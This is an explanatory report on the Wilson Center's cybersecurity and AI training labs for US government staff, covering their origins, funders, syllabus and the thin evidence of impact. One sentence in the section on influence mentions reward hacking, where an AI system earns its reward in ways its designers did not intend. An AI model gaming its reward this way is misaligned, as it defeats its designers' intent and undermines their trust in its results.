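# The Wilson Center Technology Labs: how a training series for congressional staff began, grew and moved

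## Why did the Wilson Center start teaching cybersecurity to congressional staff?

The Technology Labs, or Tech Labs, are six-week courses that teach US government staff how cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and related technologies work. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars (the Wilson Center), a Washington think tank, started the series in January 2016 with a single course for congressional staff, the Congressional Cybersecurity Lab. By spring 2025, more than 1,200 staff from Congress and the federal agencies had taken part, by the Wilson Center's own count. The Meridian International Center, another Washington nonprofit, now runs the labs, which are still free and open only to US government staff.

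Congress created the Wilson Center in 1968 as a memorial to President Woodrow Wilson and funds part of it every year, but the Center raises most of its money itself. In its yearly request to Congress, *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2017* (2016), the Center asked for $10.4 million and expected over $16 million more in private support, three quarters of it restricted to particular activities. The Center then had fourteen research programs, ten of which covered a country or region. The Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) was one of the other four. The list of STIP's subjects in *David Rejeski*, the Center's biography of the program's longtime director, includes synthetic biology, nanotechnology, geoengineering and the use of computer games and social media in public policy, but not cybersecurity.

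Congressional staff are the aides who advise members and committees of Congress and draft their bills. No member can master everything that comes to a vote, so Congress relies on aides for much of its knowledge of technical subjects. That is the reason for teaching aides rather than members. The training helps Congress only if the aides stay in their jobs and members listen to them.

### The gap in Congress

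Congress had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for members and committees until Congress closed it in 1995. Fifteen years later, Rejeski was still calling for a replacement. ScienceBlog quoted him asking for a "serious, continuous and nonpartisan capability" to assess the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of new technology. Such assessment had advanced in Europe in the meantime. In the report behind Rejeski's remark, Richard Sclove proposed a network of policy research groups, universities and science museums, and STIP was one of the founding partners. People at the Wilson Center were therefore concerned about technical advice for government years before the first lab, but they had in mind expert studies and public consultation rather than classes.

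More systematic evidence came in 2019, when the lab had been running for three years. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center drew on more than 140 interviews with current and former members of Congress, aides, lobbyists, civil-society groups and think-tank experts. According to the Harvard Gazette's *New report urges Congress to close its growing tech gap*, they concluded that Congress had let its committees and support agencies wither and had not given itself the means to absorb complex technical information. Some interviewees advise Congress for a living and could be expected to say that it needs more advice. But Laura Manley, who directed the project, said the team kept hearing that Congress was already "the most advised body in the world", and that much of the advice was biased, late or too vague to use.

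If that is right, an aide in 2015 had plenty of people offering to explain cybersecurity but lacked an explanation from someone with nothing to sell. A nonpartisan institution with a congressional charter was a plausible place to get one. The claim that few aides had any technical training rests on the impressions of people who worked with them. The Harvard interviews are useful, but they do not establish how many aides had such training.

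### Jane Harman's argument

Jane Harman served nine terms in the House as a California Democrat and then led the Wilson Center from 2011 to 2021, according to Aspen Ideas' *Jane Harman*. In October 2015 she wrote *Advice for Congress, the weakest link in cybersecurity* for Passcode, a cybersecurity feature of the *Christian Science Monitor*. She began with the fight between law enforcement and Silicon Valley over encrypted communications, which she judged the government had lost. She argued that the government should work with the technology companies instead of continuing to fight them, since American firms and the American government both wanted a secure internet.

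Harman then argued that Washington could not expect anyone in the industry to take it seriously while its own defenses were so bad. Her main example was the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps federal workers' personnel records, which had just admitted that the thieves took five times as many fingerprints as it first estimated. She also noted that Facebook had not invited government agencies to join its new platform for sharing information about cyber threats.

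Harman then turned to Congress, which she thought needed to improve more than any other institution. The Senate still required unanimous consent before anyone could use a calculator on the floor. Harman wanted members to have first-hand experience of the technologies they were supposed to regulate, including encrypted chat and the anonymizing browser Tor. Otherwise, companies such as Apple and Snapchat would end up making some of the country's most important decisions on security and civil liberties instead of elected representatives.

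To show how far Congress had to go, Harman cited a 2013 Federal News Radio survey of government workers. It asked whether members of Congress had the knowledge or background to legislate properly on issues such as cybersecurity and cloud computing, and seven of the 708 respondents said yes.

That is 1 percent. If the 708 were a random sample of federal workers, the true share answering yes would very probably lie between about half a percent and 2 percent. But the sample may not have been random. Harman did not say how the station found its respondents, and a broadcaster's poll often reaches whoever cares to answer. The question was also leading, because it opened by reminding respondents that Congress was facing such issues "more than ever". And federal workers had other reasons to think badly of Congress in 2013, a year of furloughs and a government shutdown. The survey is decent evidence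 that Congress had a dreadful reputation among the people who answered, but weak evidence of what members knew, because nobody tested them. The question left out aides, the people the lab would set out to teach, so the survey is no evidence about them.

The Office of Personnel Management is also an awkward example, because it supports Harman's point about credibility much better than the claim that Congress lacked knowledge. The agency belongs to the executive branch, and it failed to protect its computers. The fingerprints would have been stolen even if House aides had understood network security perfectly well.

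Harman ended with three priorities for Congress. It should enforce basic precautions such as strong passwords and two-factor authentication. It should narrow the talent gap with Silicon Valley, since few aides and even fewer members understood surveillance or encryption as well as the industry did. And it should argue abroad for an open internet, against Chinese pressure on American firms and France's wish to have Google apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" worldwide. Harman did not propose a course, even for the talent gap, where the advice was to recruit technologists. Congress could not match Facebook's pay, but it could offer them the chance to do something for their country. The lab that opened three months later addressed the same gap by teaching people Congress already employed, which a think tank could do without waiting for Congress to change how it hired.

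### From a foreign policy course to a cybersecurity lab

The Wilson Center already had a course to copy in its Foreign Policy Fellowship Program, which brought House and Senate aides of both parties together for six weeks of seminars on world affairs. That program seems to have grown out of the Congressional Foreign Policy School, a pilot funded by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker. The Hewlett Foundation's *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars* (2015) describes a plan for two pilot sessions of six to eight weeks, with 20 to 25 aides in each, and a yearly study trip to see the developing world's problems firsthand. Hewlett reasoned that few members of Congress knew foreign policy well, and that the aides they relied on often did not either. The Wilson Center told Congress that roughly 300 aides had gone through the fellowship program by February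 2016.

FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber*, a January 2016 report in a trade publication on government technology, says Harman had the idea for a cybersecurity version after the foreign policy course drew interest on Capitol Hill. The new course closely followed the old one. The Wilson Center's *Foreign Policy Fellowship Program* describes weekly seminars with outside experts, a simulation in which aides play the part of the legislative branch, and an alumni network for those who attend at least five of the six sessions. The Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* describes a course with the same length, the same attendance rule and much the same role-playing, but involving hackers instead of foreign crises. The advice to applicants is also nearly word for word the same, except that fellows should aspire to a career shaping foreign policy and lab participants to one shaping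 national security policy. The Center later reused the format for its AI Lab.

The Hewlett Foundation paid for the new course as well. On 17 November 2015, it awarded the Wilson Center $400,000 over 24 months to create the lab. Its stated aims were to introduce non-expert policymakers to the fundamentals of cybersecurity in a nonpartisan way, and to give future cybersecurity leaders in Congress a boost and a lasting network. These efforts were meant to lead to better-informed policy. The public notice of the grant includes no target for how many aides the lab should teach or measure of what they should learn.

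The lab also suited the Wilson Center's own interests. Congress supplied over a third of the Center's budget and had urged it to give priority to public outreach, and the lab's students worked for the people who voted on that money. In the February 2016 request, the Center's leaders mentioned the lab, which they had "recently started", in the same paragraph as the fellowship program and more than 250 meetings on the Hill in the previous fiscal year. Those interests help to explain why an institution known mostly for its work on Russia, China and Latin America would teach aides about computer networks.

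The first session began in January 2016, and within the month the lab had a waiting list for later ones. The list shows that aides wanted to take the course, though cybersecurity may not have been the only draw, since the program was free and came with a network of colleagues. Meg King, who ran the lab, told FCW that the subject frightened people because it was technology and they might have no idea how it worked. "It's that scary factor that we are trying to remove," King said. Her aim was more modest than Harman's goal of closing the gap with Silicon Valley. She wanted aides to be able to follow a conversation about cybersecurity without fear.

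### Meg King

King had worked on cybersecurity legislation as a congressional aide, the same job the participants held. From 2008 to 2011, according to the World Economic Forum's *Meg King*, she was a senior aide to the head of a House Homeland Security subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk. The Wilson Center's *Meg King* says that in that job she negotiated the House introduction of the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, key parts of which became law in 2015, and steered through the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in 2010.

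Harman had chaired that same subcommittee, as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Jane Harman* notes, and left Congress in 2011. King was therefore very probably Harman's aide before they met again at the Wilson Center, though the biographies do not state this directly. In between, King worked on the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, where she drew up the strategy for a new effort in sub-Saharan Africa to fix digital and physical security gaps at high-risk facilities. At the Wilson Center she advised its president on strategy and national security and directed the Digital Futures Project, which studied how new technologies were shaping policymaking. The Center now calls King the founder of the Tech Labs, while FCW credits Harman with the original idea. The two accounts are consistent if King built the course that Harman proposed.

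### Seattle, and more money from Hewlett

In August 2017 King took the lab to Seattle, where the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies hosted twelve participants for two days. The school's *48-hour cybersecurity bootcamp at UW* (2017) describes the trip as the lab's first visit to the city. The participants came from congressional offices for seven states, the Senate commerce committee and the House oversight committee, and one came from the military academy at West Point. Boeing talked to them about aviation security. Microsoft covered cybercrime, internet-connected devices and its proposed "Digital Geneva Convention", and Amazon covered connected devices and artificial intelligence. The group also met university researchers, people from the Pacific Northwest's national laboratory and the state's chief information security officer. The Carnegie Corporation of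 New York, another foundation, paid part of the cost.

The trip followed the pattern of the foreign policy program, with Seattle in place of a foreign country. It also exposed a difficulty with the whole idea, which is that the people who know most about these technologies often work for the companies that Congress may want to regulate. The Digital Geneva Convention, for example, was a policy that Microsoft was promoting. Balancing the class by party does not address this problem. The professors and public officials on the program may have offset it to some extent, but the aides also heard from Boeing, Microsoft and Amazon, all interested parties, within 48 hours.

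On 29 August 2017, Hewlett added a $45,000 supplement for three months (Hewlett Foundation, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, 2017). On 16 February 2018, it gave another $305,000 to continue the lab for 24 months (Hewlett Foundation, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, 2018). The dates suggest that the supplement was meant to cover the gap between the two larger grants, since the original 24 months ran out in mid-November 2017 and three more months would have carried the lab almost to the next award. The three grants total $750,000. The last was about a quarter smaller than the first for the same length of time, which may only mean that a running course costs less than a new one.

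### When the lab began, and where it belonged

The sources differ on the founding date. NVIDIA's *Meg King*, a biography from her later employer, dates King's founding of the Technology Labs to 2015, while the Wilson Center counts participants from 2016. Both can be right, since the grant came in November 2015 and the first class met in January 2016, but 2016 is the better date for the course itself.

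The lab's place within the Wilson Center is less clear. The Center later called the labs the main training offering of STIP, but in Seattle in August 2017 King appeared as director of the Digital Futures Project. The Wilson Center's *Program Staff* lists only King and one program assistant for that project, and its *Digital Futures Project* presents the congressional labs as part of the project's work. STIP was losing its director, Rejeski, at about the time the lab opened. The European Forum Alpbach's *David Rejeski* dates his start in the post to 2000, and SOIF's *David Rejeski* gives his tenure as 15 years, which puts his departure in or near 2015.

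King took over STIP at some later point. When STIP and the Digital Futures Project jointly hosted *All Geopolitics is Local*, an undated Wilson Center event on how states prepare for cyberattacks, she directed only the Digital Futures Project. By the time the Wilson Center published *Beyond the COVID-19 horizon* during the pandemic, she directed both.

The lab probably started with King in the Digital Futures Project and came under STIP when she did, sometime between August 2017 and the pandemic. But the project may have been part of STIP all along, as the joint event could suggest, in which case the lab was too. None of these sources shows which account is correct or gives the date of King's appointment.

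## How did one cybersecurity course grow into a series with an AI Lab?

The Wilson Center began its second course, the AI Lab, in 2018 or 2019. It kept the form of the first course but taught machine learning instead of network security. Over the next six years, the Center added courses for the executive branch, a short-lived course on digital assets and a second level for people who had finished the AI Lab. Most of the known funding for teaching AI came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose other spending in Washington later became controversial.

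### The first AI Lab

No announcement of the first AI Lab has been found, so its date has to be inferred. On 1 June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) announced its "sixth fellowship series" on artificial intelligence, so five had already taken place. The first would have met in the fall of 2018 if the Center ran three series a year, or around the beginning of 2018 if it ran two.

The lab more likely began in the fall, because Open Philanthropy made its first grant for AI seminars at the Center in July 2018. If that grant paid for the lab, the lab is unlikely to have started earlier. It could also have started in early 2019, but not much later, because *A Year of Insight and Impact*, the Wilson Center's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in September 2019, describes aides in the AI seminars drafting a privacy bill with an OpenAI text generator. The report lists those seminars under STIP,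 so at least the AI course belonged to that program before the pandemic.

*Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* identifies Pauwels as director of a Wilson Center AI Lab whose mission was to develop an ethos of responsible innovation. That sounds like a research effort rather than a class for aides, so the name "AI Lab" is not a reliable guide to when the class began.

### Online, and into the executive branch

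The sixth series was also for congressional staff, but it was the first the Center announced as an online course. It met on Fridays from 12 June to 24 July 2020, with a week off for Independence Day. The Center was still teaching AI online more than two years later.

The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ* stated a "strong preference" for applicants who worked on the Hill. Executive branch employees received that preference only if they were on loan to a congressional office. By October 2021 the Center had opened the labs more widely. King, who now directed STIP, told a House task force on AI that the program trained both congressional and executive branch staff. In the fall of 2022 the Center offered agency staff their own course, the *Executive Branch AI Lab*, inviting mid- to senior-level officials to six online sessions between 16 September and 28 October.

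This was a bigger change than it looks, because Harman's original argument concerned Congress. Agencies employ their own engineers and scientists, and they run the programs that Congress oversees. But the personnel-records breach that Harman cited was an agency's failure, which was a reason to teach officials too. The Wilson Center later said it had separate tracks because of the two branches' "different learning needs and perspectives."

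King also told the task force that the Center would offer individual AI trainings to members of Congress the following month, November 2021. Until then it had taught aides rather than members. The Center's later descriptions of the labs mention only courses for staff, so the trainings for members probably did not become regular, if they happened at all.

### Digital assets and masterclasses

The next new subject was cryptocurrency. The Wilson Center's *Digital Assets Lab* offered congressional staff five sessions between 6 May and 10 June. The schedule omits the year, but it was almost certainly 2022, when both dates fell on Fridays, the labs' usual day. The course covered blockchains, digital currencies issued by central banks, and stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value. King had been writing about the subject for the Center, including in a memo called *The Cryptocurrency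 Codex*.

By early 2025 the Wilson Center had dropped its Digital Assets Lab and listed labs only on AI and cybersecurity. It gave no reason, and the course has no known funder.

The Center could also cover a subject in a masterclass, a single seminar for people who had already completed a lab or the Foreign Policy Fellowship Program. The Wilson Center's *AI, Semiconductors, and the Importance of Technology Education for Policymakers* lists classes on 5G networks, infrastructure protection, AI safety and space. It also describes a two-part class on AI and computer chips, held behind closed doors so that people could speak freely. Its author, Donald McLellan, was a partner at the firm BDT & MSD and a co-chair of the Wilson National Cabinet, a group of the Center's supporters.

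McLellan acknowledged that the class benefited both sides. Staff could question experts on chips, and people from the industry could learn what worried policymakers. McLellan concluded, among other things, that the United States urgently needed semiconductor policy and immigration rules that attract talent. The Center also held a three-hour class on quantum technology on Capitol Hill with QED-C, a consortium that promotes the American quantum industry. The speakers, who came from companies including IBM, AT&T and Lockheed Martin, explained the technology but also raised export controls and immigration, in which their employers had obvious interests.

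### From King to Wicker

King was still director of STIP in October 2021. On 19 January 2023 the Wilson Center's *Science and Technology Innovation Program* (2023) introduced Kellee Wicker as the program's new director. The handover therefore probably happened in 2022, most likely late in the year. Harman had left in 2021, so the Center lost both of the labs' originators within about two years. King became a senior executive at the Department of Homeland Security and later director of technology policy and strategic engagement at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

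The Wilson Center hired Wicker from NewDEAL, a nonprofit that supports moderate state and local officials, where she was chief operating officer. She had degrees in public policy and Latin American studies and had worked on robotics, data analysis and web design. King had been a congressional aide, but Wicker's biographies, including the Meridian International Center's *Kellee Wicker*, mention no job in Congress.

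Under King, the series grew from one subject to at least two, and probably three, and expanded to include the executive branch. Under Wicker, the Center concentrated on AI, added a harder course and moved much of the teaching back into the classroom. The executive branch course of fall 2022 is hard to credit to either director because it fell so close to the handover. It is also unclear how much of the later change was Wicker's choice, because AI had become a much larger part of the government's business by 2024 and any director would have felt the demand.

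### The Advanced AI Lab

The Advanced AI Lab began as a pilot in the summer of 2024. An early version of the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* announced a course for congressional alumni starting on 28 June, but the Center then made it a joint course for both branches and moved the start to 12 July. Applicants had to be alumni of the introductory AI Lab, so the teachers could assume they knew the basics. According to the Center's application form, the topics included the most advanced AI systems, AI safety and open-source models.

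The revised schedule in the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* had three courses between July and December 2024:

- the joint advanced course, from 12 July to 6 September;
- an advanced course for executive branch alumni, from 6 September to 18 October;
- an introductory course for executive branch staff, from 25 October to 13 December.

Each of the three courses had six sessions, four of them in person. Two of the courses excluded congressional staff, the labs' original students. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* lists another advanced course, scheduled for 21 March to 2 May 2025.

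### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended five grants to the Wilson Center for AI seminars or training. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, published its own notices of the grants.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $400,000 over two years | A series of in-depth AI policy seminars |
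| February 2020 | $368,440 over two years | To continue the seminars |
| June 2020 | $496,540 | To organize additional seminars |
| April 2021 | $291,214 | To pilot an AI policy training program |
| January 2022 | $2,011,251 over two years | An AI policy training program for congressional staff and other policymakers |

The total is about $3.57 million, nearly five times what the Hewlett Foundation gave for the Cybersecurity Lab. More than half of it came from the last grant. Open Philanthropy first published that grant as $2,023,322, but Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* gives a lower figure.

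None of the notices names the AI Lab. The last grant almost certainly paid for it, because that grant funded a Wilson Center program that trained congressional staff in AI. The first three grants were for "AI policy seminars", and the claim that they also paid for the AI Lab is an inference.

This is a good inference because the first grant came at about the time the lab probably started, and the Center called the lab an "Artificial Intelligence seminar series" in its 2019 annual report. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* confirms that the third grant came in the month the sixth series opened.

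The fourth grant is the main difficulty, because Open Philanthropy said in April 2021 that the grant would "pilot" a training program, and the AI Lab had already run at least six times by then. The pilot may have been for something new, such as the executive branch course or the trainings for members. Alternatively, some of the earlier money may have gone to other kinds of seminars, in which case the Open Philanthropy total overstates what the lab received.

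Other funders are harder to find. Hewlett's last known grant for the Cybersecurity Lab ran out in about February 2020, and Open Philanthropy's last known grant, which covered two years, ended in about January 2024, before the Advanced AI Lab began. The Wilson Center told Congress in its *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) that most of the donor money for specific programs came from foundations, with a growing share from individuals and companies, but this does not identify who paid for the labs after the Open Philanthropy grant.

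### What Open Philanthropy wanted

When it made the first grant, Open Philanthropy said the seminars could inform AI policy discussions and decisions in Washington. It also hoped they would "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key part of its strategy for AI policy grants. It gave the same reasons for the June 2020 grant. By 2022 the stated goal was to give policymakers more access to technical expertise. Open Philanthropy placed the seminar grants and the 2022 grant in its program on potential risks from advanced AI.

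Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures described the aim of the February 2020 grant differently. Open Philanthropy again wrote of informing discussions and decisions, while Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* describes the seminars as raising the "salience" of AI policy in Washington. A funder can inform officials about a subject they already care about, but raising its salience means getting them to care about it more. That is closer to advocacy, even if the funder takes no position on any bill.

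### The dispute over influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. A nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed many of the fellows. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one, and a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

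Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress toward the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which such rules would affect. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused Horizon of having a conflict of interest.

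Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions and did not screen applicants for ideology, that its fellows and donors had a range of political views, and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. The lack of screening is only a partial answer, since a program can still tilt if the people who apply share its funder's worries. But some fellows had published criticisms of apocalyptic arguments about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a disciplined lobby. Horizon's defenders could also point out that it filled a gap, because lawmakers needed people who understood the technology. The argument continued in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made similar charges about White House staff.

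None of the critics in these accounts named the Technology Labs or the Wilson Center. Their objection is also weaker against a class than against a fellowship. A fellow with an outside salary may spend a year or more helping an office make policy, while an AI Lab participant already works for the government and attends about twelve hours of seminars. The five Wilson Center grants were also modest. Lazzaro put federal lobbying by five large technology companies at nearly $69 million in 2022 alone, about nineteen times the grants' total. A dollar spent on a course may still buy more influence than a dollar spent on lobbying, because aides expect a lobbyist to have an agenda and may be less guarded with a teacher.

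The known details of the teaching do not suggest that Open Philanthropy's concerns dominated it. The introductory lab had sessions on bias, China and national security, but none had a title about catastrophic risk. In her October 2021 testimony, six months after the pilot grant, King told the task force that AI's risks were "more subtle than a dystopic future populated by robot overlords". She spent most of her time on problems such as faulty data, giving the example of a person who is wrongly refused unemployment benefits and then has trouble renting a home or financing a car. She did discuss reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers worry about this a good deal, but it is also an ordinary engineering fault.

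The Wilson Center described its congressional charter and federal funding as a safeguard for its nonpartisan mission. The charter and funding may well keep it from favoring Democrats or Republicans, but people within each party disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a nonpartisan course could still lean one way on that question. The Center's rule of disclosing gifts of $1,000 or more is a more useful protection because it lets outsiders see who is paying, though they have a much harder time finding out what aides heard, since the AI Lab was off the record.

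## What did participants learn, and is there evidence that it helped?

The outline of the teaching is fairly clear, because the Wilson Center published its admission rules and session topics and King described some of the exercises to Congress. The classes were off the record, so outsiders cannot check what teachers told aides. There is much less evidence that the training helped.

### Getting in and becoming an alumnus

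The labs were meant for mid- and senior-level staff, though the Wilson Center also considered "exceptional rising leaders" who worked for other policymakers. Applicants needed to understand how government makes decisions but did not need a technical background or a job that involved technology.

The Wilson Center planned to take no more than 25 people at a time in the early AI Lab. Applicants could include a letter of recommendation from their member of Congress, or from a chief of staff if the member was too busy, and anyone the Center turned down could apply again. On its application form for the Advanced AI Lab, the Center said it would give priority to people who could attend all six sessions and would probably not take several people from one office.

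In the later AI Labs, participants met on Fridays from 2 to 4 p.m. Technologists and scholars from companies, government and nonprofits led the sessions. The off-the-record rule was strict enough that in 2020 the Wilson Center withheld the last names of participants who praised the course. The rule presumably made it easier for aides to ask elementary questions or admit that their boss's bill was flawed.

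After each session, participants stayed to discuss the week's subject and get to know one another. This was by design, because the Hewlett Foundation had paid for a lasting network as well as a course. Participants who met the five-session attendance requirement became alumni, whom the Center could invite to private briefings, study trips and roundtables.

The Center's descriptions mention no exam or certificate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, gives a certificate to participants who attend four of the five classes in its free technology course for congressional and federal staff (*Tech Policy 202 Spring 2026*, 2026). Neither that certificate nor membership in the Wilson Center's alumni network is evidence that a participant learned anything.

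### Playing Congress in a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Lab covered how computer networks work and what defends them, who attacks them and with what tools, and what government and industry do to prevent or respond to an attack. Every week, participants also split into groups for a tabletop exercise, in which they talked through an imaginary crisis. The Wilson Center says the scenarios emphasized the legislative branch's role, but its description doesn't include an example.

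That emphasis was sensible because it matched the work Congress does. During an attack, aides can ask agencies and companies for briefings and help their bosses answer worried constituents. Afterward, Congress can hold hearings, provide money or change the law. An aide practicing this has to decide what to ask and whom to ask, which is hard without some idea of how the attack works. The exercise therefore gave participants an immediate use for the lecture they had just heard.

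### What entered and left the AI syllabus

The AI Lab's topics changed less than the technology did. The table matches the subjects the Wilson Center advertised in 2020 with the closest session titles in later courses.

| 2020 topics | 2024 sessions | Summer 2025 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| What machine learning is | AI 101 | AI 101 |
| How neural networks work | Hands-on workshop in data science and machine learning | Hands-on machine learning and use cases |
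| Current and future uses of autonomous systems | AI 102: applications and use cases | AI 102: emerging research and applications |
| The main players in AI | China and AI | China and AI |
| National security | National security, AI and innovation | National security, AI and innovation |
| None listed | Bias, transparency and fairness | Computational governance |

Some of the difference between 2020 and 2024 may be in wording, because in 2024 the Wilson Center still used the 2020 questions to describe the course in general and listed the session titles separately. The clearest additions are a session on bias and one devoted to China.

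The Wilson Center still listed the bias session in early 2025, when applications for that spring's advanced course were open, but the session was not on the summer schedule. The Center did not define the new title, "computational governance", which could mean controlling AI through the computing power it needs or governing with the help of algorithms. Teachers may well have covered fairness under that title.

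The Advanced AI Lab's wording changed in a similar way. Its application form lists a session called "Deepfakes, Disinformation, and Democracy", while the spring 2025 schedule lists "Deepfakes: Risks and Responses". The form is undated, but if it came first, the Center removed "bias", "fairness" and "disinformation" from its titles within a few months. Republicans, who had just won the White House and both chambers of Congress, were more suspicious than Democrats of those words. A nonpartisan program that needed applicants from both parties had a reason to avoid them. The Center did not give a reason for the changes, which may also have been part of an ordinary course update.

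The advanced course covered frontier development (how companies build the most capable systems), safety, open-source models, science and cybersecurity. Safety is the subject closest to Open Philanthropy's worries about advanced AI. The introductory lab had no session called "safety", but alumni could study the subject in the advanced course or in one of the Wilson Center's masterclasses.

### The exercises King described

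In *Prepared Testimony of Meg King*, King (2021) described some of the hands-on work to the House task force on AI, mostly to make the point that AI "breaks, often in unpredictable ways at unpredictable times."

Some participants drafted legislation with a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Bills follow a standard form, so they are easy to imitate, but a convincing imitation may still amend the wrong section of the law or fail to do what its sponsor wants. Drafting a bill this way in class showed participants that it can look finished before anyone has thought about the policy.

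This turned out to be useful to know. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* described AI drafts arriving in large numbers at the office whose lawyers prepare House bills. The article drew on reporting by Politico, which had found no entirely AI-written bill that was put to a vote in either chamber. The House also has an older AI tool that shows how a bill would change existing law. It returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, whereas a language model will often produce a fluent answer anyway.

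King said that the participants' draft was the "first ever AI-drafted legislation", but she gave no date, text or bill number. The draft may have been the privacy bill that aides had written with an OpenAI text generator by September 2019. Representative Ted Lieu made a competing claim in January 2023. His office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a resolution supporting Congress focusing on AI, which ChatGPT had written from a two-sentence prompt.

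The two claims conflict only if a classroom draft counts as legislation. King's testimony gives no indication that anyone introduced the participants' bill, while Lieu formally introduced the resolution, although it would not have changed any law. King's group may have been the first to draft a bill with AI, but Lieu has the better claim to the first AI-written legislation in the usual sense. That same month, Representative Jake Auchincloss gave a House floor speech written by ChatGPT, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). Auchincloss had been at King's hearing, according to the record in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), but no source connects the speech to the lab.

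In another exercise, participants loaded a picture into a publicly available generative adversarial network, which produced a distorted monster instead of a human. Such a network has two parts that train against each other, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. King did not identify the picture or explain the failure, but a likely reason is that the picture was unlike the examples the system had learned from. King's written testimony gives a comparable case, in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can keep an AI system from recognizing it. The practical lesson for an aide is to distrust demonstrations and ask which pictures failed, because a company can choose ones that work.

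Participants also used a toy model to predict whether a package would arrive on time. They tried to improve its predictions by changing the variables it used, such as the product's weight and the month of purchase. King said the exercise taught them why accuracy levels matter.

Accuracy can mislead. If 90 of every 100 packages arrive on time, a model that always predicts "on time" is 90 percent accurate but never identifies a late package, which is what the customer wants to know about. The same problem arises when an agency buys software to detect fraud, because most claims are honest. A variable can also help predict an outcome without causing it. If packages bought in December are often late, the month helps the model predict delays, but the cause may be a shortage of drivers. An aide who understands this is less likely to confuse a good prediction with an explanation.

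These exercises are good for people without technical training because they need little mathematics and each leads to questions an aide could ask a witness or a vendor. King's testimony shows what participants did, but not how much they remembered.

### Attendance and testimonials

The Wilson Center's main figure is that more than 1,200 staff took part between 2016 and spring 2025. That is about 130 a year, or roughly five full classes of 25, which is plausible for a program with several courses. The Wilson Center did not say whether someone who took two labs counted twice, or how many participants attended enough sessions to become alumni.

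The head count shows sustained demand for the courses. It also suggests that they partly met Open Philanthropy's stated goal for its largest grant, which was to increase policymakers' access to technical expertise, since participants spent about twelve hours with experts. But Hewlett wanted better-informed policy and Harman wanted a Congress that could hold its own with Silicon Valley, and a head count cannot show whether either happened.

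The Wilson Center published statements from two participants in 2020. Allison called the course "some of the best training I've ever received" and praised the experts, the size of the group and the networking. Ryan said the lab had helped the office decide which AI matters to prioritize and "whether to sponsor AI-related bills or not".

Ryan's statement is the only public claim that the labs affected legislation. It is believable, because an aide who has just taken a course on AI is an obvious person to ask about an AI bill. But Ryan did not name a bill or say whether the office sponsored more or fewer AI bills, and nobody can follow up the claim without a last name. The Center also chose both statements for a press release advertising the next course. Hundreds of people had probably taken a lab by then. It would be easy to find two people among them to praise any decent course, and nobody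 knows what the others would have said.

Accounts from outside the Wilson Center do not show whether the labs helped participants. FCW's 2016 report quoted King as saying the "response is good", but the first class had started only weeks earlier. The Jackson School wrote about the Seattle trip, but it was the host. Neither the Wilson Center nor its funders appear to have published a survey of participants or an evaluation of the labs.

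### Selection and turnover

A survey showing that alumni knew more about AI than other aides would not prove that the lab had helped. The participants had applied, which suggests that they were already interested, and the Center then picked the applicants it found most promising. Their bosses had also been willing to spare them for six afternoons. Such people would probably have learned more about AI than other aides, and worked on more AI bills, even without the lab.

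Turnover makes any lasting effect harder to find. A Congressional Research Service study of House members' offices from 2006 to 2016 found that legislative assistants had a median of 1.2 years in the job, and legislative directors 1.7. These figures understate how long people stay in Congress, because the count restarts when someone is promoted. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, from the think tank New America, puts average tenure on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years and reports that about 65 percent of staff plan to leave within five years.

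Staff turnover had not improved much by the time the AI Lab was well established. House turnover in 2022 was the second worst since at least 2001, according to LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*. In *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), Awan told House appropriators that turnover reduces Congress's expertise and legislative capacity. The point is hard to dispute, though Awan, a former House official, now runs an organization that analyzes congressional careers and was asking the House to make more use of such analysis.

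Alumni who leave Congress for a federal agency may find the training just as useful there, but those who become lobbyists take the training and contacts to a private employer. The total of 1,200 participants includes everyone who has since left Congress, so it is a poor measure of how much knowledge Congress has today.

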